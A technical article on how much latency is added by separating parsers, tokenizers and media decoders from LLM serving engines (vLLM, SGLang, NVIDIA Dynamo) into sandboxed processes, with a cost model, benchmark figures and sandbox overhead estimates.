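The crash affected SGLang's support for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different customers or tasks. The fuzzer GRIEF found it in about two minutes by mixing requests for the base model and two adapters while the KV cache was nearly full. The scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters it had loaded. SGLang would have accepted each request alone. Replaying the sequence crashed a new server in about ten seconds. SGLang's scheduler process also holds the weights, so the model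 must be reloaded after the crash.

A receiver that checks one message at a time would accept any of these requests that stayed within the operator's limits. Running a separate engine for each customer would confine the damage to the customer who caused it, but that takes more GPUs. On a shared engine, the developers have to fix the scheduler and the cache, and a fuzzer that tests requests in combination is a good way to find where fixes are needed.

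## What the separation costs in latency

A parser in the same process as the model can pass it the memory address of its results. A parser in another process has to send the results, which takes time, and a sandbox may slow the parser down as well. But two processes can work at the same time, and vLLM became faster when its developers split it into separate processes. The effect on latency therefore depends on how much data passes between the processes, how often, and how busy the server is.

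### A cost model

The delay that a process boundary adds to one exchange is roughly

added delay = *F* + *S* + *k* × *B* ÷ *W* + *s* × *T* − *G*

where

- *F* is the fixed cost of a message of any size, mainly the time the operating system takes to pass it on and wake the receiver
- *S* is the time for serialization and deserialization
- *k* is the number of times the computer copies the data, *B* is the size of the data and *W* is the memory bandwidth
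- *T* is the time the parser takes without a sandbox, and *s* is the fraction by which the sandbox slows it
- *G* is the time saved because the parser no longer holds up the GPU.

*G* depends on load. If a server has only one request, the GPU can't start until the tokenizer or media decoder has finished, so no work overlaps and *G* is close to zero. On a busy server, the GPU can generate other users' tokens while the parser works, and *G* may be larger than all the other terms combined. A split can make a busy server much faster while slightly delaying a lone request.

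A delay that occurs once per request is part of the time to first token, which is often hundreds of milliseconds. A delay that occurs at every token has to be small compared with one step of the model, which can take as little as 5 milliseconds of GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. If each crossing between processes takes 0.1 milliseconds, one crossing per token adds 2% to a 5-millisecond step and can add 50 milliseconds to a 500-token answer.

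The added latency also depends on how the server is already divided into processes. vLLM's API server already sends tokens and pixels to the engine core, so an ordinary vLLM server already incurs the latency of the message, the serialization and the copies. Running the API server under its own account with a system-call filter would add only *s* × *T*. A separate decoder process that returns its frames to the API server would add another crossing. llama.cpp's server runs in one process, so separating its parsing code would add the full latency.

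### Text, a picture and a video

The sizes below follow from the data, and the times are calculated by assuming that the computer copies memory at 10 gigabytes a second and that each message adds a fixed 0.1 milliseconds. A socket needs two copies, one from the sender into the kernel and one from the kernel to the receiver.

For a long text prompt of 8,000 tokens, the token IDs take up 32 kilobytes at four bytes each, and copying them twice takes about 6 microseconds. The fixed latency of the message is more than ten times that. Tokenizing the prompt takes about 11 milliseconds, assuming the tokenizer processes 3 megabytes of text a second and a token is four characters long. Sending the result adds 1% to the tokenizing time.

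**One picture.** A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three colour values per pixel. As 32-bit floating-point numbers, these take

1024 × 1024 × 3 × 4 = 12,582,912 bytes,

or 12.6 megabytes. Each copy takes about 1.3 milliseconds.

**A video.** For 64 frames of 448 by 448 pixels, the same calculation gives

64 × 448 × 448 × 3 × 4 = 154,140,672 bytes,

or 154 megabytes, and about 15 milliseconds per copy.

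Image files normally store each colour value in 8 bits, but the model takes floating-point numbers as input, which are four times as large. If the parser sends the 8-bit values and the model's process converts them, each copy of the video takes 3.9 milliseconds instead of 15. The conversion is one subtraction and one division per value, so it adds very little code to the trusted side, and the GPU can do it quickly.

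Data size matters more when the parser runs on a separate host. NVIDIA's *When to Use Encode-Prefill-Decode Disaggregation to Accelerate Multimodal Model Serving* reports a measured peak transfer rate of 20 gigabits (2.5 gigabytes) a second between two groups of GPU machines.

| Data | Socket, 32-bit values | Socket, 8-bit pixels | Network, 32-bit values | Network, 8-bit pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
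| 8,000 token IDs | 0.006 ms | – | 0.013 ms | – |
| One picture | 2.5 ms | 0.6 ms | 5.0 ms | 1.3 ms |
| 64 video frames | 31 ms | 7.7 ms | 62 ms | 15 ms |

These figures leave out the fixed overhead. In one of NVIDIA's tests, the first token took an average of 92.3 milliseconds to arrive for text requests and 289.9 milliseconds for image requests. Sending one picture through a socket as 32-bit values would take just under 1% of the image requests' time. The video takes longer to send, but it also takes longer to decode. Most frames in a compressed video depend on earlier ones, so picking 64 frames from a one-minute clip may require decoding all 1,800. At 900 frames a second, that takes two seconds, and the 31 milliseconds for the socket add about 1.5%.

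Shared memory can remove the copies. If the decoder writes frames directly into a region that the model's process can read, only a short message goes through the socket, and the added latency falls to about 0.1 milliseconds for both videos and pictures. For a security boundary, the region must also be sealed, which takes a system call but no copying.

The arithmetic can underestimate the latency because it omits the work Linux does the first time a program touches each 4,096-byte page of new memory. The video fills 37,632 pages. At half a microsecond per page, that work takes 19 milliseconds, which is longer than a copy takes. A server that allocates a new region for every request repeats this work each time, but reusing buffers limits it to once.

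### The split in vLLM 0.6.0

vLLM's post on version 0.6.0, from September 2024, shows how much time a server can lose without a split. The developers profiled the previous design with Llama 3 8B on one H100. The API server took 33% of the total execution time and scheduling took 29%, which left 38% for the GPU's work on the model. The API server and the engine ran in one Python process and competed for the interpreter lock.

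The post also reports that this model produced a token every 13 milliseconds under light load. If the same proportions apply, the GPU's share is 13 × 0.38 = 4.9 milliseconds, close to the figure of about 5 milliseconds in the later V1 announcement. The API server's share would be 4.3 milliseconds per token. That is over forty times as long as a message is assumed to take, so the developers had a lot to gain from moving the API server to a separate process.

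vLLM moved its API server into a separate process and connected it to the inference engine with ZeroMQ. Compared with version 0.5.3, the whole release raised throughput by a factor of 2.7 for the 8B model and 1.8 for Llama 3 70B on four H100s, and cut the time per output token to a fifth and a half respectively. vLLM does not give a separate figure for the process split, but the API server took 33% of the time in the profile. If that work overlapped perfectly with everything else, each step would take 67% as long, so the split could raise throughput by a factor of at most 1/0.67, or about 1.5. The rest has to come from other changes, such as scheduling several steps at once, which improved the 70B model's throughput by 28%, and reusing Python objects, which improved throughput by 24%.

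If the API server's work and scheduling both fully overlapped with the GPU's work, the maximum speedup would be 1/0.38, or about 2.6 times. The fivefold improvement in time per token exceeds that because the developers measured it at 32 requests a second, a load the old version probably couldn't keep up with. Once requests start to queue, a modest gain in speed can greatly shorten the wait.

Higher throughput didn't always mean lower latency. Scheduling several steps at once increased the time to first token on a quiet server, because a new request had to wait for the current group of steps to finish. Users also received tokens in bursts. The scheduling change caused these drawbacks, not the process boundary, but they are a reason to be careful with benchmarks that report only throughput.

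### V1, for text and pictures

V1 moved more of the CPU's work out of the loop that runs the model. vLLM's developers reported that it reached up to 1.7 times the throughput of V0 on text models when V0 did not use multi-step scheduling. The two versions had almost identical GPU code, so nearly all of the gain came from spending less CPU time between steps. But the developers had also rewritten the scheduler and input preparation, so the process boundary accounts for only part of the gain.

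A boundary slows large models proportionally less than small ones. Red Hat (2025) explains that the CPU overhead was more noticeable with small models because the GPU's work takes up less of each step. Likewise, a boundary that delays every token by 0.1 milliseconds adds 2% to a 5-millisecond step but only 0.3% to a 30-millisecond step. The most valuable models are generally large, so the operators who most need the protection would lose a smaller share of their speed.

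V1's gains were larger for models that accept images, because converting an image into numbers no longer blocked the GPU. Red Hat reports that in an offline test of Molmo-72B on four H100s, where only the total time matters, V1 processed about 40% more than V0 even without caching. In a test with live requests to a smaller model, Qwen2-VL 7B, the two versions differed only slightly at low request rates, and V1 did better at higher rates. This pattern would be expected if *G* depends on load.

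All of these splits were made for speed, and the test descriptions include no sandbox on either side. The tests are good evidence about *F*, *S*, the copies and *G*, but provide none about *s*.

### When transfers cost more than their copies

Cohere, which develops language models, found that moving images between vLLM's processes could take far longer than copying the bytes. vLLM's *Shared Memory IPC Caching* (2025) describes Cohere's tests of a new cache on one of its models, split across four A100 GPUs. The largest image this model accepts is 1024 by 3072 pixels, or about 9 megabytes with 8-bit values.

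vLLM already had a way to avoid sending the same picture twice. The API server and the engine core kept identical caches, so when the API server found a picture in its own cache, it could assume that the engine core had it too and send only a reference. But this works only if both sides see the requests in the same order. The engine core may reorder them before passing them to the GPU workers, so vLLM could not use matching caches there and sent the pictures to the workers through sockets.

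In the new design, the API server writes each picture once into shared memory and sends out its address. All four workers then read the same copy. The table gives the mean time to first token in Cohere's tests.

| Requests | Before | With shared memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures | 3,899 ms | 3,491 ms | 408 ms (10.5%) |
| Pictures already in the cache | 790 ms | 471 ms | 320 ms (40.4%) |

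The cost model does not predict savings this large. A 9.4-megabyte picture makes five trips, one from the API server to the engine core and then one to each of four workers. With two copies per trip, that is ten copies, which take about 9 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes a second. The measured saving on new pictures is more than forty times that.

Serialization probably accounts for part of the difference, and some requests may have contained several pictures. vLLM also attributes the gain to shorter queues, which the model omits because it covers one exchange at a time. If 100 requests arrive together and each delays the next by 8 milliseconds, the average request waits about 400 milliseconds. An operator who expects heavy media traffic should therefore treat the single-request estimate as a minimum and use shared memory from the start.

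The post also confirms that vLLM puts a single worker in the same process as the engine core to avoid extra communication between them. An operator who chooses the `mp` executor on one GPU to separate the grammar engine from the weights brings that communication back. Apart from media, the messages are small. Sending the work and returning the results would add about 0.2 milliseconds per step under the assumption above, or 4% of a 5-millisecond step.

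Cohere's cache has a security drawback because it gives the API server a path to the GPU workers that bypasses the engine core, so any check the engine core makes on the pixels would no longer apply. The workers and the API server also share the counters used to determine when the cache can discard a picture. This design could keep its speed with a security boundary added, but the workers would have to check what they read.

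Shared memory adds its own fixed delay, because a process has to open a region before it can use it. Modal, a cloud company, found this delay in SGLang's handling of shared GPU memory and replaced the slow book-keeping with a cache lookup. The change cut the mean time to first token on one workload from 965 to 838 milliseconds and the time per output token from 72 to 60 milliseconds, without moving the pixels any faster.

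### Decoding in Dynamo's frontend

NVIDIA's tests of Dynamo are more relevant to where to put a media decoder. In NVIDIA's breakdown of one multimodal workload, 43% of the time to first token passed before the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures, started. That period includes downloading and decoding. When the request path is already this slow, the few milliseconds added by a process boundary would be hard to notice.

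NVIDIA then moved downloading and decoding from the workers to the frontend, so the frontend had to send all the decoded pixels to another process. Latency still fell in a test of the vision encoder alone, apparently with 30 pictures per request. The mean dropped from 281.3 to 207.0 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile from 752.1 to 581.7.

NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6 Frontend and Cache Benchmark* compares the same feature with an ordinary vLLM server on a single GPU. Thirty simulated users each held an eight-turn conversation. Every request contained five 2400 by 1080 pixel images and 8,000 tokens of text, and the model wrote 1,024 tokens in reply.

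| Server | Mean time to first token | Inter-token latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, vLLM | 18.2 s | 21.3 ms | 0.719 |
| H100, decoding in Dynamo's frontend | 7.2 s | 28.4 ms | 0.811 |
| GB200, vLLM | 15.0 s | 15.4 ms | 0.940 |
| GB200, decoding in Dynamo's frontend | 9.5 s | 16.8 ms | 1.117 |

The five pictures take up 38.9 megabytes with 8-bit values, so one copy would take about 4 milliseconds. The time to first token fell by 11 seconds on the H100, so moving the pixels had a negligible effect on the result in either direction.

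The longer inter-token latency is more likely a side effect of the shorter wait than overhead from the separation. Multiplying requests per second by the time each one spends generating gives the average number of answers in progress. On the H100, that is about 16 for vLLM (0.719 requests a second × 21.8 seconds) and 24 for Dynamo (0.811 × 29.1). Dynamo was generating about 50% more answers at once, which makes each step slower. Counting both the wait and the generation, a complete answer took about 40 seconds with vLLM and 36 with Dynamo. That 9% reduction is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 60% drop in the time to first token.

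Both servers in the test decoded images outside the process that holds the weights, vLLM in its API server and Dynamo in its frontend, so the test doesn't compare one process with two. Dynamo's frontend decodes in a different place from vLLM's, but it is also written in Rust and spreads decoding over a pool of CPU workers. The benchmark therefore mostly shows that a well-built frontend can save more time than its messages add.

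Isolation can slow Dynamo's transfers. The frontend and the worker exchange pixels fastest if they can share memory or have network cards that write directly into another machine's memory. A frontend in its own container group may have neither, and then it uses an ordinary network connection. The thread that handles transfers sleeps for up to a millisecond at a time, and over this kind of connection some events fail to wake it. NVIDIA's *Parallel Media Decoding* reports a single-host test in which this added about 0.7 milliseconds to a 3-mebibyte read and 3 milliseconds to a 12-mebibyte read. Those are the exact sizes of the 1024 by 1024 picture with 8-bit and 32-bit values, so sending 8-bit pixels saves over 2 milliseconds here in addition to the copying time. An operator can turn off the sleep, but each transfer agent then keeps one processor core busy, and the frontend creates up to two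 agents for each set of workers.

This feature's defaults also favour speed. The frontend decodes JPEG files with libjpeg-turbo, which is written in C, although NVIDIA includes a decoder from a Rust library that the operator can select with one setting. For a frontend that decodes strangers' pictures, the Rust decoder could well be worth using even if it is somewhat slower, and the pool of workers would absorb some of the difference.

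Separation can also reduce performance if both processes compete for the same hardware. In a related test, NVIDIA ran the vision encoder in separate processes on the same GPUs as the language model. The encoder is part of the model, not a parser, but a video decoder on the GPU would compete in a similar way. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the server handled 2.62 times as many requests within the latency limit as it did without the split. The factor was 1.50 with 9 billion parameters and 0.65 with 27 billion, so the split reduced the server's capacity with the largest model. CPU decoders don't compete for the GPU, but they still need enough processor cores to avoid taking CPU time from the engine core.

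The release notes for vLLM 0.22.0, which introduced vLLM's own Rust frontend, give percentages for several GPU optimizations but none for the frontend. According to PyTorch's post on Shepherd Model Gateway, Python's lock delayed the tokenizers in SGLang and vLLM even though they were already written in Rust or C++. Replacing the Python around a parser may therefore speed it up more than rewriting the parser.

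### Work repeated at every token

Small delays add up quickly when a server repeats them for every request at every token. vLLM's *Per-request Python preprocess loop dominates decode step time at high concurrency* (2026), a GitHub report, describes an example in vLLM-Omni, a related project for models that handle several kinds of media. Before each decode step, a loop prepared the requests one at a time. With 32 requests, the loop took 8.5 milliseconds of a 10.9-millisecond step, or only about 0.27 milliseconds per request.

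If the server sent a separate message between processes for each request, 32 messages in a row at 0.1 milliseconds each would add 3.2 milliseconds to a step. One message covering all 32 requests adds about 0.1 milliseconds plus the time to copy the data. A grammar engine in its own process should therefore return all the token bitmasks for a step in one message.

The output side has the same problem in a milder form, because the detokenizer and the tool-call parser can usually lag behind the GPU. By vLLM's calculation, at one token every 13 milliseconds, the frontend has to stream about 76 pieces of text a second to each user. With 200 users at that speed, it would have to handle about 15,000 pieces a second, which leaves 65 microseconds for each. Any sandbox that adds tens of microseconds per piece would force the operator to run several frontends. Sending two or three tokens at a time would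 reduce the number of messages proportionally, and users would probably not mind.

### What a sandbox adds

How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what it intercepts. A system-call filter makes the kernel run a short check at each call, and newer Linux kernels remember which calls a filter always allows. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, handles most system calls in its own program instead of passing them to the kernel, so each call takes longer, and opening files can be very slow. In a virtual machine, ordinary calculation runs at nearly full speed, but data has to pass through virtual devices or memory shared with the host.

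WebAssembly is an instruction format in which code can access only a block of memory set aside for it. RLBox, a framework that Mozilla uses in Firefox for several small libraries, can compile a C or C++ library to WebAssembly and keep it in the same process. With no message to send, *F* almost disappears, but decoding becomes slower.

The table gives estimates of *s* × *T* for a picture that takes 8 milliseconds and 200 system calls to decode, and for a video that takes 2 seconds and 10,000 calls. The slowdowns are rules of thumb for CPU-bound programs, not results from tests on a model server, so the estimates are much less certain than the measurements above.

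| Sandbox | Assumed slowdown | Picture | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | 0.1 microseconds per call | 0.02 ms | 1 ms |
| gVisor | 2 microseconds per call | 0.4 ms | 20 ms |
| Virtual machine | 3% | 0.2 ms | 60 ms |
| WebAssembly | 50% | 4 ms | 1,000 ms |

System-call filters and gVisor add little latency to decoders because decoders spend most of their time computing. A program that opened thousands of small files would slow down much more, particularly in gVisor.

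The 50% slowdown figure for WebAssembly may be too low for video. FFmpeg gets much of its speed from hand-written processor instructions, which a compiler can't translate into WebAssembly, so the decoder would have to use its slower portable code. For a small parser, the slowdown hardly matters. A grammar compiler that takes 2 milliseconds on a typical schema would take 3. The server could also keep the compiler in the same process, so WebAssembly might be a low-overhead way to contain one written in C++.

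### Fresh processes and pools

Starting a sandbox can take much longer than running a parser in it. A small compiled program starts in a millisecond or two. A Python program that loads imaging libraries may need 300 milliseconds, and Amazon advertises a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, its software for small virtual machines. (All three are approximate and depend on the machine.)

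The travel app's video has 32 frames of 448 by 448 pixels, which take up 38.5 megabytes at two bytes per colour value. If the decoder process is already running under a system-call filter, the separation adds roughly 9 milliseconds: 7.7 for two copies, about 1 for the filter and 0.1 for the message. If the server starts a new Python process for the request, the total delay rises to about 309 milliseconds, nearly all of it start-up. That may be tolerable for a video that takes several seconds to download, and the server could start the process during the download, but it would be hard to justify for a small picture.

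A pool of running processes avoids the wait, but reusing each process gives up some protection. An attacker who takes over a pooled decoder with one file can read or alter the files it handles later. A server can get most of both advantages by starting processes in advance and discarding each one after a single use. The user doesn't wait for the start-up, but the machine still has to do the work. With 20 media requests a second, start-ups of 300 milliseconds would keep six processor cores busy, while start-ups of 2 milliseconds would take up 4% of one core. This difference is a strong practical argument for writing the decoder as a small compiled program.

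On Linux, a service can avoid repeating the startup work by loading everything once and then forking, which makes a copy of the prepared process for each request. Forking usually takes roughly one to a few milliseconds, because the copies share memory until one of them changes it. However, every copy also has the same memory addresses, so an attacker who gets an address from one copy, as vLLM's image errors once allowed, can use it against the next. Repeated guessing also becomes easier, since a crash no longer leads to a new random layout. A newly started program does get a new layout, so it is better than a fork if the operator can make it start quickly.

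The size of the pool also affects latency. One process would take 240 milliseconds to decode thirty pictures at 8 milliseconds each, while eight processes could finish in about 32 milliseconds. Eight sandboxed decoders that are each 50% slower would need 48 milliseconds, which is still five times as fast as a single decoder without a sandbox. An operator can therefore make up the lost time with more processor cores, as long as the pictures come in groups or from several users. Extra cores normally don't speed up a single large picture, because one decoder has to process all of it.

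### Measuring a particular server

The added latency depends so much on the load and the model that an operator will get a better answer from a test than from any formula. In releases that still have the `--disable-frontend-multiprocessing` flag, which Red Hat documents, the operator can compare one process with two directly. On a single GPU, switching between the `uni` and `mp` executors shows how much latency is added by moving the weights out of the engine core. To find *s*, the operator can run the same files through the decoder outside the server, with and without the sandbox.

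It makes sense to run each comparison both with one request at a time and near the server's limit. The single-request test measures the latency the boundary adds by itself, and the test near the limit shows whether queues multiply that latency or overlapping work hides it. The slowest 1% of requests are worth examining separately because an average can hide long delays for a few users. Tests with media should include images that are not already cached.
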